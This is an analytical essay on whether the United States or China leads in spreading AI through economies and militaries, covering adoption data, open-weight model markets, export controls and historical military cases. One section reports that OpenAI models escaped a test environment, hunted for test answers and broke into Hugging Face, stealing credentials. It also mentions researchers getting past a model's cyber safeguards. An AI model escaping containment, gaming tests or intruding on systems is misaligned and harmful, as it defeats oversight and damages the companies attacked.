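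In the United States, 61 percent of workers have office or knowledge jobs. Murugan and colleagues had no comparable data for China, where far more people work on farms and in factories. If China's score were 0.08 below America's, their estimate would predict a gap of about 15 percentage points in AI use, equal to the full gap Microsoft found in early 2026. China might then be spreading chatbots as well as could be expected given its workforce. But a smaller share of its people would still be getting help from them, and it would need other kinds of AI to raise productivity in the rest of the economy.

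### Robots, electricity, cloud and skills

China's clearest lead in these comparisons is in industrial robots. It had more than five times as many in operation as the United States in 2024, according to CSIS, but it also has many more factory workers. The United States has about 13 million manufacturing workers and roughly 300 robots for every 10,000 of them. China would have a higher ratio only if it had fewer than about 67 million manufacturing workers. Broad counts put the number above 100 million, while narrower counts that leave out many private firms put it well below 67 million. Whether China leads in robots per worker therefore depends on which workers are counted.

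Most industrial robots also use little AI. A robot that welds the same seam all day follows a fixed program. But a factory with such a robot already has the engineers, sensors and safety procedures it would need to install a more capable machine. China is trying to move quickly to these more capable machines. Yicai Global reports that Chinese companies had more than 400 humanoid robot products in the first half of 2026 and that CNNIC expected them to make over 100,000 units that year. These figures don't show how many of the robots will do useful work.

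China also generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2023, about 9,500 terawatt-hours, or nearly a third of the world's total. That will help it run AI on a large scale if it can get enough chips, but for now chips limit it more than power does. American companies can buy the chips but often have to wait for power.

The United States is ahead of China in cloud adoption. A firm that keeps its records and software in the cloud can often connect an AI service to them within days and let the supplier handle later upgrades, while a firm with old programs on its own machines may need a custom installation. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than twice the Chinese rate. These figures are eight years old, but CSIS still describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low. Open-weight models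 reduce China's disadvantage because firms can run them on their own computers, though this helps a large manufacturer with an IT department more than a small one without.

To compare skills, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. He chose this measure because the total number of computer science graduates, which favours China, doesn't show how well they were taught. But it fits poorly with his own emphasis on ordinary engineers, since a college can train good ones even if nobody on its staff publishes at a top conference.

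### Does China still have a diffusion deficit?

These figures were part of Ding's broader argument that China, like the Soviet Union, had a "diffusion deficit". To measure it, he used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. He grouped some of its indicators as measures of innovation, such as research spending by a country's top three firms, and others as measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rank within each group.

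| Average world rank in 2020 (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The United States ranked 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, while China ranked 33 places lower.

Average ranks can exaggerate or hide differences between countries. If forty countries have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can move a country thirty places. Many of the countries ahead of China were probably small and rich, so their ranks matter little to a contest between China and the United States. The index also predates ChatGPT and measures technology in general.

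Some of the supporting evidence has also changed. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing sources from 2019 and 2020. China now has two million robots in operation, so that claim is hard to defend. He also expected the American lead in AI to last, and quoted an article he had co-written that put Chinese language models "years, not months" behind, but they are now only months behind.

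That last mistake does not refute his claim about diffusion. If China has nearly caught up in building models while its firms are still slow to use them, its diffusion deficit has grown. He also said that China had successfully spread a few technologies, including mobile payments for consumers, while its businesses were slow to digitise, which fits the evidence from 2026 quite well. Hundreds of millions of people using chatbots would follow the pattern of mobile payments, while AI in small Chinese firms could easily follow the slower pattern of cloud software.

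The deficit therefore probably still exists in business software, but it no longer exists in factory automation. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question for AI itself, namely the shares of Chinese and American firms, by size and industry, that use AI for the same tasks.

The United States also has trouble spreading AI across industries. Between September 2023 and April 2025, an average of 15.6 percent of firms in the information industry used AI, but only 1.4 percent of construction firms did, according to Malik. By late 2026, the share among computing and publishing firms was above 60 percent, according to Fortune. High use among software companies is therefore a poor guide to use in other industries.

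CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* adds that large American firms have consistently used AI more than small ones. The gap began to narrow only when use among large firms started to fall. One reason small firms lag is that AI outside software development usually has to be adapted before it works. A machine shop may need its own combination of sensors, software and new working methods, and it cannot spread the cost over many factories as a large manufacturer can.

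American firms are also adopting Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. Airbnb's use counts as American diffusion, even though a Chinese company built the model.

### Does using AI pay yet?

AI saves time on some tasks. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre in which staff resolved 15 percent more issues per hour after the company gave them generative AI. Less experienced workers gained the most.

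Such gains are harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent, despite much better models and wider use than a year earlier. That figure covers companies around the world, not just American ones, and could include companies that saved only a few thousand dollars.

A payoff from AI should appear first in software. Microsoft reports that developers around the world uploaded code changes to GitHub, its code-sharing site, 78 percent more often in early 2026 than a year before. Proposed changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. American firms also employed 8.5 percent more software developers in 2025 than in 2024, which fits the idea that cheaper software increases demand for it. But uploads only measure activity, and a team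 may upload more changes because it is building more or because it is fixing more mistakes.

National growth figures can also mislead, because building AI adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses it well. Excluding investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, according to CSIS. Part of that investment was the data-centre boom, which shows that companies were spending heavily on AI but not that hospitals or shops were becoming more productive with it.

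McKinsey's 37 percent has no Chinese counterpart. The nearest claim, from CSIS, is that industrial digitalisation may already account for more than half of China's GDP growth. That category covers far more than AI, including factory networks and ordinary software, so the claim does not show how much AI has contributed.

Profits would be a poor way to compare the two countries even if China published them. Chinese local governments often subsidise many firms in the same industry, which then compete fiercely on price. CSIS notes that total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024, even though China's production of electric cars grew many times over. If AI lets every Chinese carmaker cut its costs by 5 percent and they all cut prices by the same amount, profits will not rise, but customers will gain and exports will become more competitive. An American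 firm with fewer competitors might keep the savings as profit. China could therefore benefit greatly from AI even if few of the firms adopting it were profitable.

Output per hour would be a better measure, preferably compared between similar firms that do and do not use AI. Researchers would still have to check that AI caused any difference, since well-run firms tend to adopt new technology earlier and would probably have done better anyway.

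### Why wide use can bring little

A country where a smaller share of workers use AI can still save more time with it. Suppose 60 percent of workers in one country use AI, but only for 2 percent of their working hours, and it cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter. That country saves 0.3 percent of its working time (0.6 × 0.02 × 0.25). In a second country, only 15 percent of workers use AI, but they use it for 40 percent of their hours and it halves the time those tasks take. That country saves 3 percent (0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5), ten times as much.

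Time saved may also be wasted. If a loan officer writes a report in one hour instead of three, but the application then waits two weeks for a committee, the customer hardly notices. The bank benefits only if it changes how the committee works or the officer handles more loans.

Much of the reported use in both countries looks shallow. In China, 76 percent of generative AI users ask it questions, while 36 percent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations, according to Yicai Global. In the United States, fewer than a third of employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year use it daily. Asking a question can be very valuable, for example to an engineer with a failing machine, but neither country's figures show how often questions are that valuable.

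To use AI more deeply, firms must give it the information it needs. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses used Anthropic's Claude models through their own software, and concluded that some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise before AI could handle complex work. For example, a model cannot plan a factory's production if half of the orders were never written down. The report also found little sign that price determined which tasks businesses gave to Claude. This suggests that cheap Chinese models will not by themselves produce deep adoption, although Claude's customers may care less about price than most firms do.

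The other changes can cost more than the technology. Firms invest about ten times as much in training, reorganisation and new processes as in information technology itself, according to research co-written by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and cited in The Scaffold, a newsletter on technology adoption. If the same ratio held for AI, a firm that spent $300 a year per worker on subscriptions would need to spend about $3,000 on everything else. But the research long predates generative AI, and agents that can rewrite old software may reduce the cost.

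The Scaffold also suggests that firms see almost no return until AI informs perhaps 30 or 40 percent of their decisions. It offers no evidence for that threshold, and the call centre improved without a company-wide reorganisation. But if most of the gain comes from reorganising, as it did with electric motors, a country could trail in every count of users for years and then pull ahead because its firms reorganised faster.

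## Who gains from supplying AI to other countries?

Airbnb benefits from using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but China's gain is less clear. If Airbnb runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight Qwen model on American servers, Alibaba earns nothing, learns nothing about Airbnb's customers and cannot switch the model off.

Unlike models, chips and cloud services bring in a lot of money and are hard for customers to replace, and the supplier's government can cut off deliveries or access. A country could therefore supply most of the models the world uses and still have less power over other countries than the one that supplies the chips and cloud services.

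### How market share could become power

Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argue that power goes to the country whose AI other countries use most widely and build most deeply into their businesses and governments. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, warns that if American rivals won a large share of the world market, they could use other countries' dependence for economic pressure. The argument has five steps:

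1. Foreign customers pay for AI, and the supplier spends some of the money on research.
2. Customers write software around the product and train their staff to use it, so changing suppliers becomes expensive.
3. Other companies make their own products work with the popular one, which becomes a standard.
4. The supplier sees how customers use its product and improves it with that data. Its government may also get hold of some of the data.
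5. The supplier's government can threaten to cut customers off.

Revenue and data strengthen the supplier, and switching costs and standards make the customer more dependent on it. But a government can use that dependence to make demands only if it can credibly threaten to withhold something.

| | Chips | Cloud services and rented models | Open-weight models on the buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
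| Revenue | Large, at each purchase | Continuous | Usually none |
| Switching costs | High, because engineers must adapt software to other chips | High for a cloud that holds a firm's records, often low for a model | Low |
| Standards | Strong, through the software that runs on the chips | Strong for clouds, weaker for models | Possible, if developers build tools around one family of models |
| Data for the supplier | Little | A lot, unless the contract forbids it | None |
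| What the supplier can withhold | New chips and support | Access, at once | Future versions |

An embargo on chips takes time to work because a country keeps the ones it has already bought. Most of the damage comes from stopping the growth of the country's computing power. Suppose its chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them every year. Two years after the supplier stops selling, it still has 60 percent of its computing power. But if other countries started level with it and doubled their computing power each year, it now has only 15 percent as much as each of them.

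With rented models, the supplier can end access in an afternoon, but the customer can often replace the model quickly. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, gives prices of about $11.25 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1.71 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A firm that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save about $95,000 a month by changing from one to the other. If testing the new model and adjusting its software cost $50,000, the change would pay for itself in about two weeks. A firm that uses 100 million tokens a month would need more than four years. Switching costs therefore hold on to small customers better than large ones, unless the small firm's software is very simple to change. (The saving would be smaller if Kimi needed more tokens for the same task.)

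An open-weight model gives its supplier the least control over the people who use it. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower built one version on Qwen and then turned to Google's Gemma, and didn't need permission for either. If a Chinese laboratory stopped releasing models, its users would be left with an ageing one, but they could switch to another laboratory's.

This protection is weaker if all the alternatives come from the same country. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. In July, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing restrictions that might stop all seven from publishing new models. If that happened, users would keep their current models but have far fewer places to get better ones. This would give China some leverage, though much less than if it could turn the models off. It would also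 give American and European developers a good reason to publish more.

### The American and Chinese offers

American companies rent out their best models and sell the chips and cloud services to run them, while Chinese laboratories compete mainly with cheap open-weight models. Muhaj and Kennedy describe the frontier as an export market with high prices and few sales. Most customers, they say, need something they can afford that works in their own language on the equipment they have. Axios quotes an AI investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic.

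That split could still suit the American companies if the 5 percent is worth enough. A law firm may use a cheap model to sort its email and pay fifty times as much for one that finds a mistake in a billion-dollar contract. CNAS leaves open how much of the market "good enough" AI will take.

A cheap model is little use to a ministry with no data centre, no money to build one and no staff to run it. According to Osaji, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a plan in September 2024 to share open-weight models, technical expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. Muhaj and Kennedy think suppliers that bundle AI with finance and help setting it up have a structural advantage where capital is scarce.

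Bundling an open-weight model with loans and infrastructure also restores much of the leverage that a supplier gives up by releasing the weights. Suppose a Chinese bank lends a government the money for a data centre, a Chinese company builds it, and the government repays the loan over ten years. The government can replace the model at any time, but it still owes the money and may need the builder for repairs, so the package could create a long dependence even if the model is free. China's shortage of advanced chips currently limits how many such packages it can supply.

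The United States can also profit from Chinese models. If a Brazilian retailer runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, most of the money goes to American companies. According to Axios, Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models partly because it is betting that models people can customise will increase demand for its chips. American companies would earn less from Chinese models if Chinese laboratories designed them to run best on Huawei's chips and Huawei could make enough chips to export.

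### What the usage figures show

In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, up from one a year earlier. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American models processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Models outside the top nine processed another 80 trillion, or 38 percent of the total, so these figures do not give either country's full share.

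American companies contributed to this change. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-July, Chinese models processed 58 percent of the tokens that American firms used on the platform.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78 percent of tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 percent at the start of December 2025. Yet customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. If both shares describe the same period, customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models.

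Chinese developers accounted for at least 83 percent of open-weight tokens over the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). DeepSeek had 46 percent of the tokens but only 31 percent of the spending on open-weight models, so its tokens cost about half as much as other developers'. Some of that money never reaches China, because independent hosting companies can run an open-weight model and charge for it themselves. Yicai Global also notes that Chinese developers have trouble turning their lead in traffic into income. Market share is therefore a weak source of research money for them.

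Tokens are also a poor measure of how much useful work a model does. AI agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and an agent usually sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 in the average request from a person. A cheap model that needs a hundred steps to fix a program would therefore rank far higher than an expensive one that fixes it in ten.

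OpenRouter also leaves out part of the market, including people who use ChatGPT directly, firms that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. These gaps hide both American and Chinese use, so they don't all favour one side. But customers who go to a platform to compare dozens of models probably care more about price than most AI customers do. A bank or defence ministry with secret data is more likely to sign a contract with a cloud company or run a model itself, so the rankings are a very poor guide to sensitive uses.

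Download counts cover some of what OpenRouter misses. Osaji reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in both monthly and total downloads, and that Qwen had become the most widely adopted family of open-weight models by October 2025. He also cites an industry estimate that up to 80 percent of developers using open-weight tools build on Chinese models, a figure many people misread as a share of all developers. Downloads may also come from automatic tests or from people who try a model once and delete it.

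According to Fortune, American models fell from roughly 70 percent of OpenRouter's traffic to about 30 percent in the year to August 2026. Such a fast shift is evidence that customers are not locked in. China has won many users, but there is little reason to think that it can keep them, since they can switch just as fast when someone publishes a better or cheaper model.

### When American models refused to help

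In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

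Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models that other companies hosted. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the models' safety filters blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

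Days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. They had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to the tests. Sherman (2026) concludes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models could have left an American company less able to defend itself. He accepts that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws that someone could exploit later, and wants governments to judge the risk of each use instead of sorting models by country of origin.

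The case is good evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face concluded, but weaker evidence that the model needs to be Chinese. Hugging Face did not say whether it had tried an American open-weight model, which it could also have run without an outside company's filters. Z.ai got very good publicity from the episode, but China gained little direct power, since Z.ai could neither see the data nor withdraw the model.

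David Sacks drew a different lesson, saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Fortune, 2026). This is a good argument for letting American models read attack logs, because blocking that task in Claude or ChatGPT does not stop an attacker who can download GLM-5.2. But it doesn't justify removing the limits on what only the strongest American models can do.

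### What Washington is doing

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, but did not remove it from the regulations until 19 November 2026. It never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

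The same document introduced limits on the computing power that foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they ship. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs Washington's permission to buy chips for a data centre in Singapore, while Microsoft can install the same chips nearby without a licence. The licence rule reduces smuggling, but it also pushes Singaporean firms towards renting from American clouds, which Washington can control more easily.

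The main US effort to promote AI exports is the programme for "full-stack" packages that Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and the government presents them to foreign buyers. William Kimmitt, who runs trade promotion at the Commerce Department, said the programme would help put the next generation of AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration.

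Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. An American company can also build a package around a French open-weight model, for example, if it does the installation and support, but it cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. American exporters therefore have to compete on price without the cheap models that many American firms use at home.

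The programme started slowly, with delays and confusion before applications opened in April, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies had submitted 78 proposals by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The government had intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete, which would have put the last decisions in September. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the government chose the first 33 consortia in mid-November ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

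Development finance is the least certain part of the American offer. Consortia can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and insurance against political risk, but selection guarantees none of these, nor an export licence. Selected packages get faster reviews and a priority referral to the lending agencies, which apply their usual standards. If a Chinese package already included a loan, a poor country would be comparing it with an American package whose financing might still be refused.

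In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the US government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. They are right, because the United States gains nothing from promoting a sale of Nvidia chips to a rich German firm that would have bought them without help. Government support makes a difference when, for example, a loan persuades a Kenyan ministry to choose an American system over a Chinese one. The application rules favour markets where American support could influence such a choice, but they allow the government to back a package for any market.

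The largest recent deal was separate from the programme. On 23 November Washington agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Data centres run by American companies will get 200,000 of them, and Qatar's national AI company will get 100,000. The deal requires checks on customers and on who can access the chips, physically or remotely.

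Selling these chips abroad does little to slow the American frontier effort. Even if all 300,000 were as powerful as Nvidia's B300, they would equal only about 4 percent of estimated American production in 2026 alone. The sale also brings in tens of billions of dollars and leaves American companies in charge of most of the hardware. Provided that the security checks work, the frontier race and the diffusion race hardly conflict in this case.

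### Can a country win by buying?

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest shares of working-age people using AI in Microsoft's estimates, well over half in each. Neither has a frontier laboratory. If winning means higher productivity, they may be doing better than the countries that build the models, because they can buy the results of research without paying for the failed experiments. But both are small and rich, and many larger countries lack the electricity, money and trained staff to copy them.

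Countries that buy AI from abroad depend on the supplier and can lose access suddenly, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

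Washington issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It was not trying to force concessions from anyone. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but if its finding was right, the order took an American model away from foreign customers while attackers kept the ability that worried officials.

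The suspension probably did little economic damage, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model that had been out for three days. The precedent matters more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in American controls on frontier models. A foreign hospital now has to consider that a model it rents could be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the hospital or its country.

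Muhaj and Kennedy had warned three months earlier that governments will not build important systems on a supplier whose rules keep changing. This limits the usefulness of being able to cut customers off. A government benefits most from the threat if it almost never carries it out, because each cutoff loses the supplier revenue and future influence and gives other customers more reason to look elsewhere.

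Buyers can also weaken the threat of being cut off by keeping an open-weight model ready as a fallback. Suppose the American models a country rents add 1 percent to its output, and an open-weight model could provide 80 percent of that gain. Losing the American models permanently would reduce the country's output by 0.2 percent with the fallback and 1 percent without it. The fallback therefore removes four-fifths of the supplier's leverage, even if the country never uses it. It would remove less if closed models pulled further ahead.

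But a fallback model needs chips to run on. If a country rents those from an American cloud as well, Washington could cut off both. A government that worries about this needs some computing power of its own, enough for its hospitals, banks and public services, though not necessarily for everyone's chatbots. Qatar's 100,000 chips would be more than enough. If each were only as fast as an H100, they could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about two days. A country with that many chips mainly lacks people who know how to train a frontier model.

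Few countries can bargain as Qatar did. Its chip deal followed a 2025 economic partnership agreement that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion. That is several times Qatar's yearly output, so the figure is more a pledge than an actual payment. A country without that much money to offer can still play the United States and China off against each other, for example by running Chinese models on American chips, as long as neither government makes it choose between them.

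## Do armies gain more from inventing first or adopting widely?

An army usually gains more from adopting a new technology widely than from inventing it, because most technologies change wars only after many units have learned to use them. Being first can be decisive if a few people can do enormous damage with the invention before the enemy has it. AI has military uses of both kinds.

### Money and reorganisation

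In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a military can use an innovation only if it can pay for it and make the changes it requires in recruiting, training and operations. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*. The table shows how these two requirements affect who adopts an innovation. Three of the examples are Horowitz's cases, as Chavez describes them in a review of the book.

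| | Little reorganisation | A lot of reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Almost everyone adopts it, for example a better rifle sight | Flexible organisations adopt it, for example suicide bombing |
| Expensive | Rich states adopt it, for example nuclear weapons | Very few states adopt it, for example carrier warfare |

Past success can make reorganisation harder. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA had fought for decades by other methods and never took up suicide bombing, while the younger al-Qaeda did. The United States and China can both afford AI, so on this theory the difference between them will come mostly from how well their armed forces can reorganise.

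Nobody has a good measure of that ability. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to estimate how flexible they were, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international relations scholars, argued that size would be a better measure. Unless researchers can measure the ability in advance, adoption-capacity theory risks being circular in the same way as Ding's theory about training.

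### The aircraft carrier and the dreadnought

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but Japan and the United States gained much more from the invention. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers operating as one force, and carriers later decided the main naval battles of the Pacific war.

Britain's trouble was partly organisational. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft from 1918 until 1939, so the navy had few senior officers who had made their careers in flying, and it entered the Second World War with slow biplanes. Other reasons were that Britain was poorer than the United States and expected to fight closer to land, where an enemy could use airfields. Even today, according to Chavez, most countries would rather threaten carriers with submarines and missiles than learn to operate carriers themselves.

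An invention can also hurt the country that introduces it by making that country's existing weapons obsolete. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that they lost most of their military value. Britain had far more of these older ships than anyone else. Horowitz argues that this helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany did not have a large old fleet to rebuild or abandon. For example, if Britain had 40 battleships and Germany had 20, and Britain then launched a new type that made them all useless, Britain's lead would shrink from 20 ships to the one new ship.

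Britain then outbuilt Germany and still had the larger fleet in 1914, so it kept command of the sea, but it had to pay for a second fleet to do so. The United States would be in a similar position if AI-guided drones ever made its aircraft carriers and crewed fighters obsolete, since it has more of them than China does.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb was very expensive to develop but required hardly any military reorganisation. The United States already had a bomber that could carry it after some modification. One specially trained unit dropped two bombs in August 1945, and no other unit had to change how it fought. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb. The Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians disagree about whether that or the bombs mattered more.

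Horowitz notes that even a crude nuclear weapon is enormously powerful, so the first country to have one did not need many, or good ones. Being first clearly helped the United States against Japan, which had no bomb and no prospect of getting one soon. It helped less against the Soviet Union, which the American monopoly did not force into submission. People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage imagine something like the American position in the summer of 1945, but with an advantage that keeps growing.

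### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect AI to affect armed forces much as electricity did. They extend the economic theory of diffusion to what they call *general-purpose military transformations*. A general-purpose technology improves many military tasks and increases what civilian factories can produce for a war, but both effects take decades. Their *industrial dependency hypothesis* is that militaries gain most if they can draw engineers, equipment and know-how from a strong civilian industry in the same technology.

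From the 1870s, armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs and telephones, and later for radio. Each gun crew on a battleship had previously aimed for itself, but electricity let one officer calculate the range and fire all the heavy guns together. By 1914, more than forty years after the British navy introduced electric firing, about half of its battle fleet had this system.

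Militaries were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it. Senior officers disliked it because captains who could receive orders at sea lost their independence.

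Experts in the early 1900s mostly expected electricity to produce super-weapons. A 1911 magazine article imagined that by 1950 armies would fight with waves of electricity that destroyed everything for hundreds of miles. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But in the First World War, radio intelligence was one of the most valuable uses of electricity, and British codebreakers exposed a German telegram that helped bring the United States into the war.

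Electricity also helped factories produce weapons in large numbers. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Much of that increase came from wartime government orders, but factories without cheap power would have struggled to fill them.

### Why Russia fell behind

Russia was the first country to use electronic warfare in combat, when its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. Yet in 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and captured about 100,000 men, partly because they could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. The Russians lacked the equipment and trained people to encrypt their messages, and one of their two main armies there had only 25 telephones.

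The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not replace them when the war cut off imports.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain all this without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines, a narrow technology with few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as the best foreign boats, so it was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment.

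This check is weaker than it looks, because a poor country can put its best engineers to work on 18 submarines but not in every regiment. The comparison is good evidence that broad technologies require more from a country than narrow ones do, but it does not show whether Russia mainly lacked an electrical industry or money and schools. The submarines also depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can support only limited conclusions.

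### What this implies for AI

Ding and Dafoe expect AI's largest military effects to come more from many improvements in areas such as logistics, communications and intelligence than from autonomous weapons. They think a broad supply of competent engineers will matter more than a few star researchers. They calculate that AI's full effects could take until around the 2050s to appear if it follows the same timetable as electricity.

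Horowitz had suggested that if military AI stays close to civilian AI, it could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe also reject this idea, answering that an army with one dynamo has not electrified. By the same reasoning, an army can download a model in an afternoon without changing how it operates.

The date is the weakest part of their argument, because they wrote before ChatGPT and AI agents can now do some of the engineering that delayed earlier technologies. But the US Navy's trouble with radio was mostly about authority, and an agent cannot settle who gives orders to whom. War could settle that faster, and armed forces that seem to need decades to adopt a technology in peacetime may need only a few years once they are losing. In 1942 Britain founded a corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000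 members.

Ding makes weaker claims about diffusion in military affairs than in economics. He told the Senate in 2023 that it may be right to prioritize innovation when judging military power, but added that being the first to field a system is very different from adopting it throughout a force.

### Can the Pentagon keep up with American laboratories?

Besides slow procurement and a lack of early access to new models, Kahl and Mitre blame a government culture that resists change. The Pentagon has since tried to speed up. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Its January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that goal would be a drastic change, since Graylin said that certifying a model for national security work takes more than twelve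 months.

The difference matters because the best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind the best American ones. If American forces get a new model one month after its release, they have it about two months before a rival could download an equivalent. If they get it after twelve months, the rival could have had an equivalent for nine. The American army would then be worse equipped despite the country's better laboratories, though the rival would also need time for approvals and training, which could reduce or erase its lead.

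Getting access to a chatbot is also easier than putting AI into weapons. An AI system that steers a missile or helps fly an aircraft usually has to go into a weapons programme. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that major programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even a first version. A frontier lead of a few months can't make up for that delay. Software that runs on ordinary computers can arrive much sooner, so the wait will be shortest for office work and intelligence reports and longest for weapons.

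### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The number rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

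The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, in a country that spends several hundred billion dollars a year on defence. The total is too low, because some of the most important purchases are probably secret, but the published contracts look more like many trials than an effort to re-equip an army.

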